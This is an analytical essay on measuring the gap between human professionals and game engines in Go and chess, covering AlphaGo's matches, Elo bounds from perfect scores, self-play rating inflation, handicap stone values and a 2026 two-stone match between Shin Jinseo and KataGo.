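Later engines support the verdict on move 78 that Redmond reached in about a day without an engine of that strength. Go Magic reports that Black was still winning comfortably after the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a KataGo review, found that the engine would have kept a comfortable lead in the continuation. According to a second-hand report that wineandgolover relayed in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Aja Huang of DeepMind told an audience in June 2016 that the repaired program now found the right reply.

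It is less certain which of AlphaGo's moves lost the game. In the forum test, Leela Zero played the same replies for Black as AlphaGo up to move 83, including move 79, which Hassabis had called the mistake. It then chose a different move, and the post's author concluded from the rest of the play that Lee's wedge was not enough to win. If that is right, Black could still have recovered after move 79. But the test used a small network to play both sides, and White might have won with moves it did not find.

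When AlphaGo's play collapsed after move 87, experts hesitated to trust their own judgment. At the press conference, a journalist said that many of the moves had made no sense to them, but that they had not been sure the mistakes were really mistakes. This caution was understandable after three defeats, and it followed from Yudkowsky's rule of inference. But the rule was wrong here, since even Irpan, who had played only about ten games of Go, could see that one of the moves was awful.

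### How Yudkowsky's conjecture held up

Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, when only two games supported the suspicion that Lee had never really been ahead. The first game fits this conjecture well. Modern engine analysis puts AlphaGo ahead from early on, and its lead grew gradually, but the main English commentator still thought the game was close just before it ended. If Redmond did expect Lee to win, he was wrong even about who was ahead.

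The second game supports the conjecture less firmly, because the evidence that AlphaGo was ahead from the midpoint comes from its own evaluation, which the fourth game showed could be badly wrong. The published figures for the fifth game have the same weakness, although Lee's defeat makes a steady AlphaGo advantage more plausible. Some of the ground Lee lost in that game was lost perceptibly. Fan could name several of the moves that hurt him, including the retreat at 79 and two attempts to reduce AlphaGo's influence at 85 and 87. After those two, AlphaGo's estimate was 84 per cent, up from 76 ten moves earlier.

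Professionals saw that AlphaGo was ahead in the third and fourth games, and they saw it lose its lead in the fourth. This is evidence against any general claim that they could not tell when it was ahead.

Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that professionals sometimes could not recognise AlphaGo's moves as powerful even after seeing them. Move 37 is a reasonable example, at least for the first few minutes after it was played. But Fan described a jump at move 40 of the fifth game that loosely connected White's groups across the board. Nobody with him had foreseen it, yet everyone accepted it as right once it appeared. Recognising a good move after someone plays it is much easier than finding it. Professionals were better at recognising good moves than Yudkowsky's claim suggests, and worse at adding up what all the moves were worth.

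It is hard to say how much worse, because the commentators of 2016 gave verdicts such as "very close" instead of numbers, and "very close" can mean an even chance of winning or a lead of one point. They were also speaking live, to an audience that included beginners, and had little time to analyse. A fairer test would stop a game at fixed points, ask each professional for a score lead and a chance of winning, and compare these estimates with those of several engines. It would also give some players an hour per position and others a minute, to measure the effect of analysis time, since Redmond's view of move 78 changed overnight.

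### Why the lead is hard to see

Fan wrote that professionals consider judgment the most difficult part of Go. A player must evaluate the whole board and decide whether each local exchange was good or bad, and the hardest part is finding something to compare it with. Knowing that an exchange gave Black 12 points and White a strong wall does not help until the player knows what the wall is worth.

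Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, described how strong players judge who is ahead in a 2026 interview with Frank Lantz. They count the territory that is already fairly secure, then estimate what Morse calls the balance of power, the points that each side can expect to gain from its strong positions and lose through its weak ones. If Black is 30 points behind in territory, the player asks whether Black's power is worth at least 30 points, and gets a feeling of being a slight or a heavy favourite.

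A player can count secure territory exactly but has to estimate the value of power. If a player values Black's power at 30 points and is wrong by a tenth, the 3-point error is larger than the 2.5 points by which observers thought AlphaGo would have won the fifth game. The problem is worse against an opponent like AlphaGo, which does not favor secure territory and may hold most of its advantage in power.

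Small errors are a second difficulty. Morse said that losing one point is almost a severe mistake for a player like Shin Jinseo, the South Korean ranked first in the world. Losses of a tenth or two-tenths of a point are common and nearly impossible to account for. Against an engine, a professional typically falls behind through many of these small losses, with only an occasional error large enough to notice.

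Reading out a variation does not reveal an error of a fraction of a point. Any single continuation ends with a whole number of points on the board, so two moves that differ by 0.2 points may lead to the same score in every line the player checks. The difference appears only in the average over many continuations, which an engine can estimate but a human cannot. A player can therefore fall well behind without making any move that a commentator would identify as the cause.

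Morse also distinguished between reading, which means working out sequences of moves, and judging the resulting positions. He thinks Shin read better than KataGo during their 2026 handicap match, and that the two generally read at a similar level. But when Shin followed two very different lines to positions where he was ahead by about 7, 8 or 9 points, he could not reliably tell which was better. Morse considers this the main difference between top humans and engines.

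This is one expert's opinion, and some of Morse's other remarks in the same interview fit poorly with it. He said that until that match, humans who started a fight with a strong engine had always lost, and fights depend heavily on reading. He also described studying a game that KataGo played against itself and concluding that it had missed a clever tactic some 50 moves ahead. The engine's records showed that it had found the tactic and chosen that line anyway, because it was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point. Separating the two skills would require asking players for the best sequence in some positions and only for the score in others.

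The fourth game with Lee supports part of Morse's view. Whether move 78 worked depended on concrete sequences in a limited area, which professionals judged better than AlphaGo did. They did worse in the first and fifth games, where they had to weigh influence across the whole board.

### Where experts still add something

Professionals are good at explaining a lead once they know it exists. At a dinner that Fan attended, Nie Weiping, a Chinese professional, analysed the opening of the fifth game using *tewari*, a technique of removing matching stones or reordering moves to expose inefficiency. He imagined the board without four white stones and four corresponding black ones. The balance stayed roughly the same, but Black's remaining stones were clearly too close together in one place and too cramped in another. The full exchange had gained Black something, but not enough to make up for the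 inefficiency. At move 26 AlphaGo put White slightly ahead, at 56 per cent, and Nie's analysis gives a reason for that lead that players can use in other games.

Chess provides a more controlled test of whether experts can learn from a stronger player's judgment. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines its search chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games.

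Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and attempted new positions built on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players are too few to estimate how large the benefit is in general, and the study measured how well they found AlphaZero's moves rather than how well they judged who was ahead. Still, the results suggest that strong players can learn some of what they miss, so an expert who has trained with engines may be a better judge than the commentators of 2016 were.

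Experts can also find specific mistakes in an engine's play. Morse said that Shin, when commenting on his own championship games, sometimes calls KataGo's recommended move an error and names a better one. Such a claim is much easier to check than a verdict on the whole board, because someone can play Shin's move, let the engine search longer from there, and see whether its evaluation moves in his favour. People who work on KataGo welcome positions that it misreads, particularly complicated ones where a group's survival is at stake, because they can train the program on them.

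## How much can wins and losses alone reveal?

Nobody disputes who won a finished game, so results don't depend on human judgment, but they are hard to turn into a measurement when one side always wins. Master, the version of AlphaGo that later faced Ke Jie in Wuzhen, won all 60 of its online games against professionals between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017. With a perfect score, the Elo formula for the rating gap divides by zero. Wilson (2023) explains in *MinStrength* that even a chess player rated 2400 should occasionally lose to players rated 1600, and that only an infinite rating predicts a perfect score. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap, the value that makes the observed result most probable, is therefore infinite.

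The record can still rule out small gaps. If Master lost such games at a rate q, its chance of winning 60 in a row was (1 − q)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 4.9 per cent, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.951 and a gap of 516 points. With 95 per cent confidence, Master was at least 516 points ahead. The record sets no upper bound, because a program 5,000 points ahead would also have won all 60 games. For a run of n wins, the highest plausible loss rate is about 3/n, so doubling the run raises the lower bound by about 120 points.

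The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Sixty wins in a week are weak evidence of how Master would have done once professionals had studied its games and looked for weaknesses. In all but one game, the players also had only 20 or 30 seconds per move for most of the game. This probably hurt the humans more than the program, so the gap may have been smaller in slow games.

Master's opponents ranged from a 1-dan professional to Ke Jie. The bound holds for the average gap over the 60 games, because winning every game is less likely against opponents of varied strength than against equal opponents with the same average gap. It does not hold for Ke alone, who was stronger than most of the others. Master beat him three times online and three times in Wuzhen, and six straight wins establish only that the gap was at least 75 points.

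### Ratings for perfect scores

A chess player's performance rating is the rating at which their expected score in an event would equal their actual score, so it becomes infinite when they win every game. For a perfect score, FIDE, the international chess federation, adds a notional 800 points to the opponents' average rating, whether the player won one game or eleven.

*Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (Ismail, 2023) proposed a rule that accounts for the length of a winning streak. It finds the win probability w at which a player would have a 75 per cent chance of winning n games in a row, so that wⁿ = 0.75, and converts w into a rating. One win against a player rated 2700 gives 2891, and five such wins give 3191. Bobby Fischer's 20 consecutive wins in 1970 and 1971, against opponents with an average rating of 2705, give 3441. For scores other than zero or perfect,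 the rule gives the ordinary performance rating.

Wilson instead finds the lowest rating at which the result would still fall within the range that covers 95 per cent of a player's expected results. When Fischer beat Bent Larsen, rated 2660, by 6–0 in 1971, this minimum was 2737. If Fischer had walked out after winning the first game, the minimum would have been 2426, below Larsen's own rating.

The table applies each method to longer and longer runs. The figures are points above the average opponent.

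| Method | 6 wins | 60 wins | 600 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDE's fixed bonus | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Ismail's 75 per cent rule | 524 | 927 | 1,328 |
| 95 per cent lower bound | 75 | 516 | 920 |
| Wilson's minimum | 77 | 477 | 877 |

Ismail's rule and the 95 per cent lower bound use the same equation, but Ismail's rule sets the chance of the winning run at 75 per cent and the lower bound sets it at 5 per cent. For Master, the two results differ by 411 points, and the 60 games give no basis for choosing between the two percentages. Wilson's minimum differs slightly from the lower bound because it uses a two-sided range and approximates the results with a bell curve, which fits badly near a perfect score.

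*Performance Rating Equilibrium* (Ismail, 2024) addresses a different weakness of performance ratings, which is that they rely on opponents' earlier ratings even if those opponents played unusually well or badly in the event. The newer method solves for all the players' ratings together, so that each player's expected score equals their actual score. For a 2017 tournament in Palma de Mallorca, it raised Levon Aronian's performance rating from 2821 to 2857 because his opponents had done well.

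The method uses the 75 per cent rule for perfect scores, and it would fail on Master's record. The rule places a professional who lost once to Master 191 points below it, and one who lost five times 491 points below. But it also places Master 927 points above its average opponent. No set of ratings can meet all these conditions, so the calculation would push the ratings up until they reached the ceiling that Ismail imposes.

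### From Lee Sedol to KataGo

When one player wins every game against another, results against intermediate opponents can help measure the gap between them. Under the Elo formula, adding two rating gaps means multiplying the corresponding odds of winning. If A beats B ten times for every loss, and B does the same against C, each gap is 400 points. A should then be 800 points ahead of C and win 100 games for every loss. Short matches can measure the two smaller gaps, even if A and C would have to play hundreds of games to produce a few upsets.

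One way to compare Lee Sedol with today's engines starts with his 4–1 loss to the AlphaGo Lee version of AlphaGo, a score that converts to a gap of 241 points. But even if the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five games 19 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent lower bound on its lead is −113 points, so we can't conclude from the match alone that the program was stronger.

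In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play for three days, then matched it against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, with the same time limits as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. Its estimated lead is infinite, with a lower bound of 607 Elo points.

No game connects AlphaGo Zero with KataGo. Jane Street described KataGo as comparable to the other leading open-source engines after its second training run, but those engines had not played AlphaGo Zero either. In *Bot strength*, a 2020 discussion on a Go forum, one player reviewed AlphaGo Lee's games and argued that it was weaker than later programs, but admitted having no solid proof. Leela Zero and a later AlphaGo had both rated one of its moves in the second game against Lee as an overplay that Lee could have punished. Such a review can suggest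 which program is stronger, but it doesn't measure a gap that could be added to the sum. KataGo also keeps changing, and in July 2026 it added support for a new type of network, the transformer, that is stronger than all its earlier ones.

If KataGo is at least as strong as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, it is at least 494 points stronger than Lee was in 2016, with at least 90 per cent confidence. That figure is the sum of the two lower bounds, −113 and 607. Lee would then win at most about one game in 18.

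DeepMind's published ratings give a much larger figure. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days at 5,185. That version was therefore 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Adding the 241 points from the Seoul match puts it nearly 1,700 points above Lee Sedol, who would win about one game in 16,500 against it.

The 327-point gap between the ratings of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and Master has good support, because Zero won their match of slow games 89–11, which implies a gap of 363 points. The 1,119-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee is much harder to check. A gap that large implies one upset in about 630 games, so the estimate depends heavily on the Elo formula being accurate for very lopsided pairings. The ratings also came from games played at five seconds per move.

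A 2026 match tested the end of the chain more directly. With a two-stone handicap, Shin Jinseo lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two. Lantz described the handicap as roughly one extra move at the start. Whether the result fits a 1,700-point Elo gap depends on how many points a stone is worth between players this strong.

### What distorts the sum

Ratings based on a chain of programs trained by self-play tend to exaggerate progress. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

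Part of the exaggeration comes from how developers select new versions. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best one if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games. A network of exactly equal strength would pass this test by luck about once in 50 attempts. Anyone adding up the measured gaps would then credit it with at least 35 points it had not gained. Genuine improvements that pass partly by luck also look larger than they are. These errors accumulate over hundreds of versions.

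A new version may also have learned to exploit weaknesses particular to its predecessor, which helps less against other opponents. Shawul (2019), in *best way to determine elos of a group*, attributed the inflated self-play rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, mostly to testing each network against the one before.

Ratings from separate lists cannot be compared unless players on the different lists have played each other. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list leaves all its predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a member named chut asked how many stones stronger than a top professional a rating of 12,000 was. Another member replied that the scale put random play at zero and that self-play had inflated it at least a few times over. DeepMind had tied AlphaGo's scale to known players, so the 6,815-point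 difference between a Leela Zero rated 12,000 and AlphaGo Zero does not measure how much stronger Leela Zero is.

Even on a single list, the rating gap between two programs can depend on who else is playing. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, saw this on CGOS, a server where programs play one another. In *CGOS source on github*, Coulom (2021) expected a newer and stronger Crazy Stone to receive a much lower rating than its predecessor. A possible reason was that a middle group of older programs had left. Those programs had easily beaten GNU Go, a much weaker program, and lost easily to neural-network programs. Without them, the neural-network programs' ratings had to be based directly on games against GNU Go.

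Suppose a neural-network program is 400 points above the middle group, which is 400 above GNU Go. Adding the two gaps gives 800 points, which means the network program should lose one game in 100 to GNU Go. If it loses three because of an occasional bug or blunder, the gap calculated from their games against each other is only about 600 points. Coulom concluded that the Elo model is wrong when different kinds of program play each other.

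In extreme cases, results can even rank players in the wrong order. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. These opponents won more than 99 per cent of their games against KataGo when it played without search, which implies a gap of about 800 points. Yet they play ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs can beat them. Adding the gaps would put those amateurs more than 800 points above KataGo's network, even though the network is far stronger than the amateurs in normal play.

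### Draws hide the margin in chess

A strong chess engine can outplay its opponent for a whole game and still draw, because a small advantage is often not enough to force checkmate. Each draw counts as half a point, so when most games are drawn, the score stays near 50 per cent and the Elo gap stays near zero. Noomen (2021), in *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available*, described two test matches between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. When the engines chose their own openings, all 100 games were drawn. When they started from roughly balanced openings, each engine won two games and the other 96 were drawn.

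Noomen chooses openings for the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose organisers deliberately start games from positions that favour one side. The two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If White's starting advantage is close to the border between a draw and a win, a slightly stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black, taking the pair of games 1.5–0.5. The score would probably be 1–1 from a balanced opening, with two draws, and would also be 1–1 from an opening that is lost for Black, with each engine winning as White.

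In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl measured the effect with two engines, Stockfish 16 and Torch 1. The engines played 1,000 games from each set of openings, all with the same time limit.

| White's advantage after the opening | Stockfish won | Drawn | Stockfish lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 pawns | 347 | 537 | 116 | 82 |
| 1.05 to 1.14 pawns | 430 | 329 | 241 | 67 |

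Stockfish's lead was more than five times as large with the moderately unbalanced openings as with the balanced ones. If we treat the games as independent, the balanced openings would also have required about five times as many games to give the same confidence that Stockfish was stronger. The fall from 82 to 67 points could be chance, but it fits Pohl's warning that openings with too few draws produce too many 1–1 pairs.

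A test in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on Stockfish's GitHub page, shows how common such pairs can be. Two copies of the engine played 1,000 games from another set of unbalanced openings, with one copy allowed to search twice as many positions as the other. The copy with the larger search won 416 games and lost 122. About a quarter of the openings were so lopsided that this copy still lost when it played the worse side.

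Dropping the draws does not reliably recover the hidden margin. With the balanced openings in the table, Stockfish won 64 games and lost 20, which would convert to 202 points. With a second set of balanced openings, it won 78 and lost 11, or 340 points. The estimates differ this much because so few games are decisive.

Engine rating lists show the same compression. A contributor to *Testing depend largely on good Openings*, a computer-chess forum thread, noted that the top five engines on one list were within four points of one another with fairly balanced openings, and guessed that unbalanced ones might widen that gap to 40 or more. In *The Alternative Unofficial UHO 119th Amateur Series Division 1*, Modern Times compared an ordinary tournament, in which about 93 per cent of games were drawn, with one using Pohl's openings, in which 58 per cent were. In the second, White won 303 of the 728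 games and Black won one, so the engines differed almost entirely in how often they won with White and avoided losing with Black.

TCEC's organisers want decisive games partly to entertain the audience and partly to make the result depend less on luck. If 95 of the 100 games in a final are draws and the champion wins three to two, luck may have decided the title. In the 2015 final, 89 games were drawn. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) reports that the organisers were by then taking some of the openings from Pohl's collection. In the final of early 2026, Stockfish won 41 games, lost 23 and drew only 36.

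Developers have also begun to count pairs of games. Stockfish's 2026 announcement of version 19 reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, and more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. The gaps of 15 and 82 points between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 each predict results from a particular kind of starting position, and the Elo scale provides no basis for treating either as the true gap.

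### How many wins would be enough?

A short record can establish which of two players is stronger under the conditions of the match. If they were equally strong, a given player would have only a 1 in 32 chance of winning five straight games. Establishing a large gap takes far more games: about 950 straight wins to show with 95 per cent confidence that the gap is at least 1,000 points, and about 300,000 to show that it is at least 2,000.

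Master's 60–0 record therefore barely distinguishes between programs of very different strength. A program 1,000 Elo points ahead of its opponents would win all 60 games 83 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 points ahead would do so almost always. Even knowing the Elo gap would not reveal how many points on the board or handicap stones Master could have given its opponents. Of its 60 wins, 45 came by resignation and one on time. The other 14 games were counted, and Master won them by an average of 3.3 points, though its margin may have been reduced by slack moves.

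Each game provides more information about the gap between two players when the stronger one loses more often. One game between evenly matched players provides about as much information as 80 games in which one player is 1,000 rating points ahead. A handicap that brings the stronger player's score down towards 50 per cent makes each game as informative as one between equals, but the games then measure the size of the head start.

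## How many stones can Go programs give the best professionals?

To find a break-even handicap, the stronger side gives a head start, which the players increase until each side wins half the games. The method needs no reference engine or commentator, and it removes slack moves.

Stones are a coarse unit. If professionals lose most games against a program when they take two stones and win most when they take three, the break-even handicap could be anywhere within a range of about 14 points. Players can adjust the handicap in smaller steps by starting with an empty board and changing komi. Nate Morse, the American teacher whom Lantz interviewed, practises against KataGo by playing Black and receiving 35 points.

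### What a stone is worth

In an even game, Black moves first and gives White about 7 points of komi in return. If Black passes on the first move, White gets to move first, so a fair game would require White to give up those 7 points and give Black another 7. The pass therefore loses Black about 14 points, twice the komi. The Go blogger antti (2020), in *Table*, used the Japanese komi of 6.5 points and got 13.

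Handicap games between professionals point to the same value. In *KataGo : How many stones ?*, a forum discussion that Vargo started in 2020, Bill Spight wrote that he had compiled statistics on these games in 1976 and found that a stone was worth about 13¾ points. Professionals at the time estimated 10 points.

A two-stone handicap is worth about one and a half stones. Black moves first in an even game anyway, so only the second stone is an extra move. That move is worth one stone, and the missing komi is worth another half. In general, a handicap of n stones without komi is worth n − ½ stones, so a one-stone handicap is worth half a stone, or about 7 points.

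At 13 points per stone, two handicap stones come to 19.5 points. Morse puts them at 18 or 18.5, and *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, puts them at about 17. antti got two different values from KataGo, which estimated Black's score lead with two stones on the board at 17.9 points but rated both sides' chances as equal at a komi of 21.5. The table compares these balancing komi values with Spight's figure.

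| Handicap stones | (n − ½) × 13¾ points | Komi that balances the game, according to KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 35 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 64 |
| 9 | 116.9 | 122.5 |

Estimates from 1970s statistics and a 2020 neural network differ by at most 5 per cent. KataGo's direct score estimates were 5 to 17 per cent lower than its balancing komi, and a reader of antti's post pointed out that the estimates become less reliable in lopsided positions. News reports of the 2026 match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo gave Shin's head start as 18.5 points. That figure presumably came from a direct score estimate, so the balancing komi may have been a few points larger.

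The missing half stone also means handicaps cannot simply be added together. Suppose A and B each win half their games when B takes one stone, and so do B and C when C takes one stone. Each gap is half a stone, so A is one stone stronger than C. If A gave C two stones, C would receive a head start of one and a half stones and win more than half of the games.

### From stones to Elo points

Converting stones into Elo points also requires knowing how much the margin varies from game to game. Under the old European formula, a stone was worth about 240 Elo points between top amateurs, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.80. If a stone is worth 14 points on the board and margins follow a bell curve, the margins in those games have a standard deviation of about 17 points.

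Strong engines are much steadier. At the start of the last game in the 2026 match, Shin was 18.5 points ahead with a 99 per cent chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). An engine's percentage is based on both sides playing equally well from there. A 99 per cent chance with an 18.5-point lead implies a standard deviation of about 8 points in the final margin, which makes a stone worth about 550 Elo points.

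A game between an engine and a human should fall between the two. If each player contributes half the variance in both kinds of game, the standard deviation for a top amateur against an engine is √((17² + 8²)/2), or about 13 points, and a stone is worth about 310 Elo points. Top professionals make smaller errors than amateurs, so a stone is probably worth between 310 and 550 Elo points when one of them plays an engine.

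These figures are rough, but we can use them to check DeepMind's ratings, which put the strongest AlphaGo Zero nearly 1,700 Elo points ahead of Lee Sedol. If winning margins follow a bell curve, a win for Lee at that gap lies 3.84 standard deviations from the average. AlphaGo Zero's average lead would be 31 points on the board if the standard deviation is 8 points, and 50 if it is 13. Lee would therefore have needed three or four stones. But if a professional breaks even at two stones, the gap is only about 430 to 800 Elo points.

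### DeepMind's ladder of versions

David Silver told the audience in Wuzhen in 2017 how many stones each version of AlphaGo could give to an older program. According to Okun, AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015, could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone, which had reached amateur 6-dan level. AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and Master could give AlphaGo Lee three.

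The handicaps add up to ten stones. If DeepMind's test games had no komi, the head starts were worth 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5 stones, or 8.5 in total, so Master should have been able to give Zen a nine-stone handicap. DeepMind rated Master 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Dividing that by the 2.5 stones of the last step gives about 450 points per stone, within the range calculated above.

Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to AlphaGo Lee. If handicaps between programs also applied to humans, Lee would probably have needed three stones or more against Master. But Silver warned that they may not. An AlphaGo that receives three stones may play slack moves that give back its lead, whereas a human professional would try to keep it.

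To estimate how many stones KataGo could give a professional, Vargo used a weakened KataGo in the professional's place. Limited to 35 passes of search per move, it won about 48 per cent of its games against an early Leela Zero network that Vargo considered roughly professional in strength. He then gave this version handicap stones against KataGo with a full search.

With three stones, the weakened version won only 11 of 35 games against a KataGo that searched 1,600 positions per move. With five stones, it won 4 of 10 against one that searched 8,000. Wu then released a version that, when it receives a handicap, treats its opponent as stronger and plays more conservatively. Vargo repeated the tests with this version as Black and changed nothing else. Black won 28 of 35 games with three stones and all 10 with five.

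At three stones, this change in style improved Black's results by about 380 Elo points. Against the deeper search, Black had needed about five stones or a little more to break even. With the new style, Black won 6 of 10 games with only three. Ten games are too few to locate the break-even point, but the change is too large to be luck. Wu wrote in the same discussion that the first tests had probably overestimated the plausible handicap, because professionals who take stones also play more conservatively. He thought even the new version might overestimate it, since KataGo's handling of handicap games was "still pretty basic".

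Silver's warning therefore has experimental support, although from a different program. AlphaGo's ladder may be even more inflated than Vargo's first results, because KataGo gives some weight to the score even when it is winning, while AlphaGo gave it none.

KataGo learned both styles from lopsided training games. In some of its games against itself, one side gets up to eight times as many passes of search as the other, and the network receives this ratio as part of its input. The side with more search learns to steer towards positions in which a shallow search goes wrong, while the other side learns to avoid them. In *KataGo new run*, a forum discussion from January 2020, Wu wrote that a player with a large lead against a stronger opponent should avoid such positions by playing solid moves, staying out of unnecessary fights, and perhaps giving up a few points where keeping them would require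 sharper play.

The stronger side learns to exploit a copy of itself that searches less, not a human. It never meets an opponent who has memorised long sequences, or one who reads fights as well as it does but misjudges the whole board. The handicap KataGo can give a weakened KataGo can therefore differ from the one it can give a professional, even when both players know how to protect a lead.

### Fine Art, Golaxy and Handol

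Handicap games against actual professionals avoid this problem. Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, has played many of them online. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that after an upgrade on 10 January 2018, Fine Art gave professionals two stones in 34 games and won 30. One of those wins was against Ke Jie, in 77 moves on 17 January.

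Thirty wins in 34 games is 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 73 to 95 per cent, so two stones were clearly not enough for these opponents. On the bell curve, a player who wins 88 per cent of the time is on average 1.19 standard deviations ahead, even after giving the head start. Including the head start, the total gap is 28 points if the standard deviation is 8 points, and 34 if it is 13. That puts the break-even handicap between two and a half and three stones.

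Morse gave Lantz a similar account of Fine Art's later games. Giving two stones, the program usually wins more than 90 per cent of its games against an average professional, and perhaps a little under 90 per cent against the very best. But these are casual games that any professional can ask for, with one minute per move, no serious prize money and little else at stake.

Golaxy, another Chinese program, had a slightly better record a few months after Fine Art's run. According to Pandaily's *Another Win for Robots* (2018), it won 28 of 30 online games after 16 April 2018, then beat Ke Jie on 27 April, when he resigned after 145 moves. The report mentions no handicap, so these were presumably even games. Golaxy's win rate was 93 per cent and Fine Art's was 88 per cent, but Fine Art had given away about 18 points before each game began. Ke said that he had not been far behind Golaxy in the opening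 and that the game was decided in the middle. A two-stone head start might have kept him in front for longer, but nobody can tell from even games whether he would have won.

Lee Sedol played the South Korean program Handol in December 2019. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019), written between the second and third games, explained that the handicap was an unusual mixture of stones and komi. Lee had won the first game with it and lost the second. If he placed two stones and Handol kept a komi of about 7 points, his head start was worth only 11 or 12 points. One win with such a small head start is surprising given Fine Art's record at two stones. Lee could easily have been lucky, or Handol could have been weaker than Fine Art.

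### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The first serious match at two stones came in July 2026, when the Hankyung media group held three games in Seoul to mark the tenth anniversary of Lee's match against AlphaGo. According to 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, someone proposed a game between Shin and AlphaGo when Hassabis visited South Korea in April, but Google objected.

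Shin chose the handicap himself. He said that beating an AI in an even game was impossible, that he would probably be the favourite with three stones, and that two were worth trying. The Yonhap news agency said afterwards that most people in the Go world had expected KataGo to win the match and would have considered a single win for Shin a success.

Shin had five hours per game, followed by a single overtime period of 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报 reports that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The only account of the hardware is a machine-written DoNews item, *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, which lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Shin received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win. Two wins would also earn him a car worth about 100 million won.

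In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's first move was a rare one, a high approach to a corner, three spaces away from Shin's stone. Morse told Lantz that it had made him think KataGo was in its handicap mode, in which it looks for moves that will confuse a weaker player. As Morse recalled Shin's post-game interview, Shin thought that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, so he started too defensively. He then tried to make up for it by invading the centre and starting a fight. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned after 245 moves.

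Two days later, Shin used the opening to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He chose the flying knife, a long and notoriously complicated joseki, or established corner sequence, that gives both sides a roughly equal result if neither goes wrong. By the time it ended, a large part of the board was settled and Shin still had most of his lead. Morse thought that KataGo's search had treated the sequence as difficult for its opponent, when Shin had memorised the answers by studying with KataGo.

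The plan worked until the middle of the game, when KataGo counterattacked. Shin said afterwards that he had thought for a while he was losing, although DoNews reports that an engine's estimate of his chance of winning never fell below 89 per cent. He won the fighting and went on to win the game by 4.5 points after about 4 hours and 50 minutes. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, says no professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before, even with two stones.

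KataGo opened the third game differently, but Shin again avoided trouble. According to 观察者网, there was little fighting and both sides mostly built territory. At move 80 Shin attacked at the top of the board and gained influence over a large area stretching into the centre, which he turned into territory. He was winning easily by then but kept playing carefully and recounting the score. 천 (2026) reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* that he won by 11.5 points in 221 moves.

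### What three games can show

Shin won two games out of three against KataGo with a head start of one and a half stones. Suppose that, before the match, his chance of winning such a game seemed equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. After two wins and one loss, the probability that his chance lies below x is 4x³ − 3x⁴. The middle 95 per cent of this distribution runs from about 19 to 93 per cent, and the probability that he was the favourite in each game is 69 per cent.

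Expressed in points, the same range for KataGo's advantage over Shin in an even game is roughly zero to 30 if the results have a standard deviation of 13 points, and about 7 to 25 if the standard deviation is 8. The result makes it unlikely that Shin needed four stones, but it hardly helps to choose between one, two and three.

Shin's result in the three games counts against the larger rating gaps. If KataGo were 1,700 Elo points stronger than Shin, he would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of winning two or more of them. If Shin is 200 points stronger than Lee was in 2016, the gap would fall to 1,500 and the chance would rise to about 3 per cent at most. But self-play may have inflated the 1,700 points, and nobody has shown that KataGo, on this hardware and with 20 seconds per move, was as strong as the best AlphaGo Zero.

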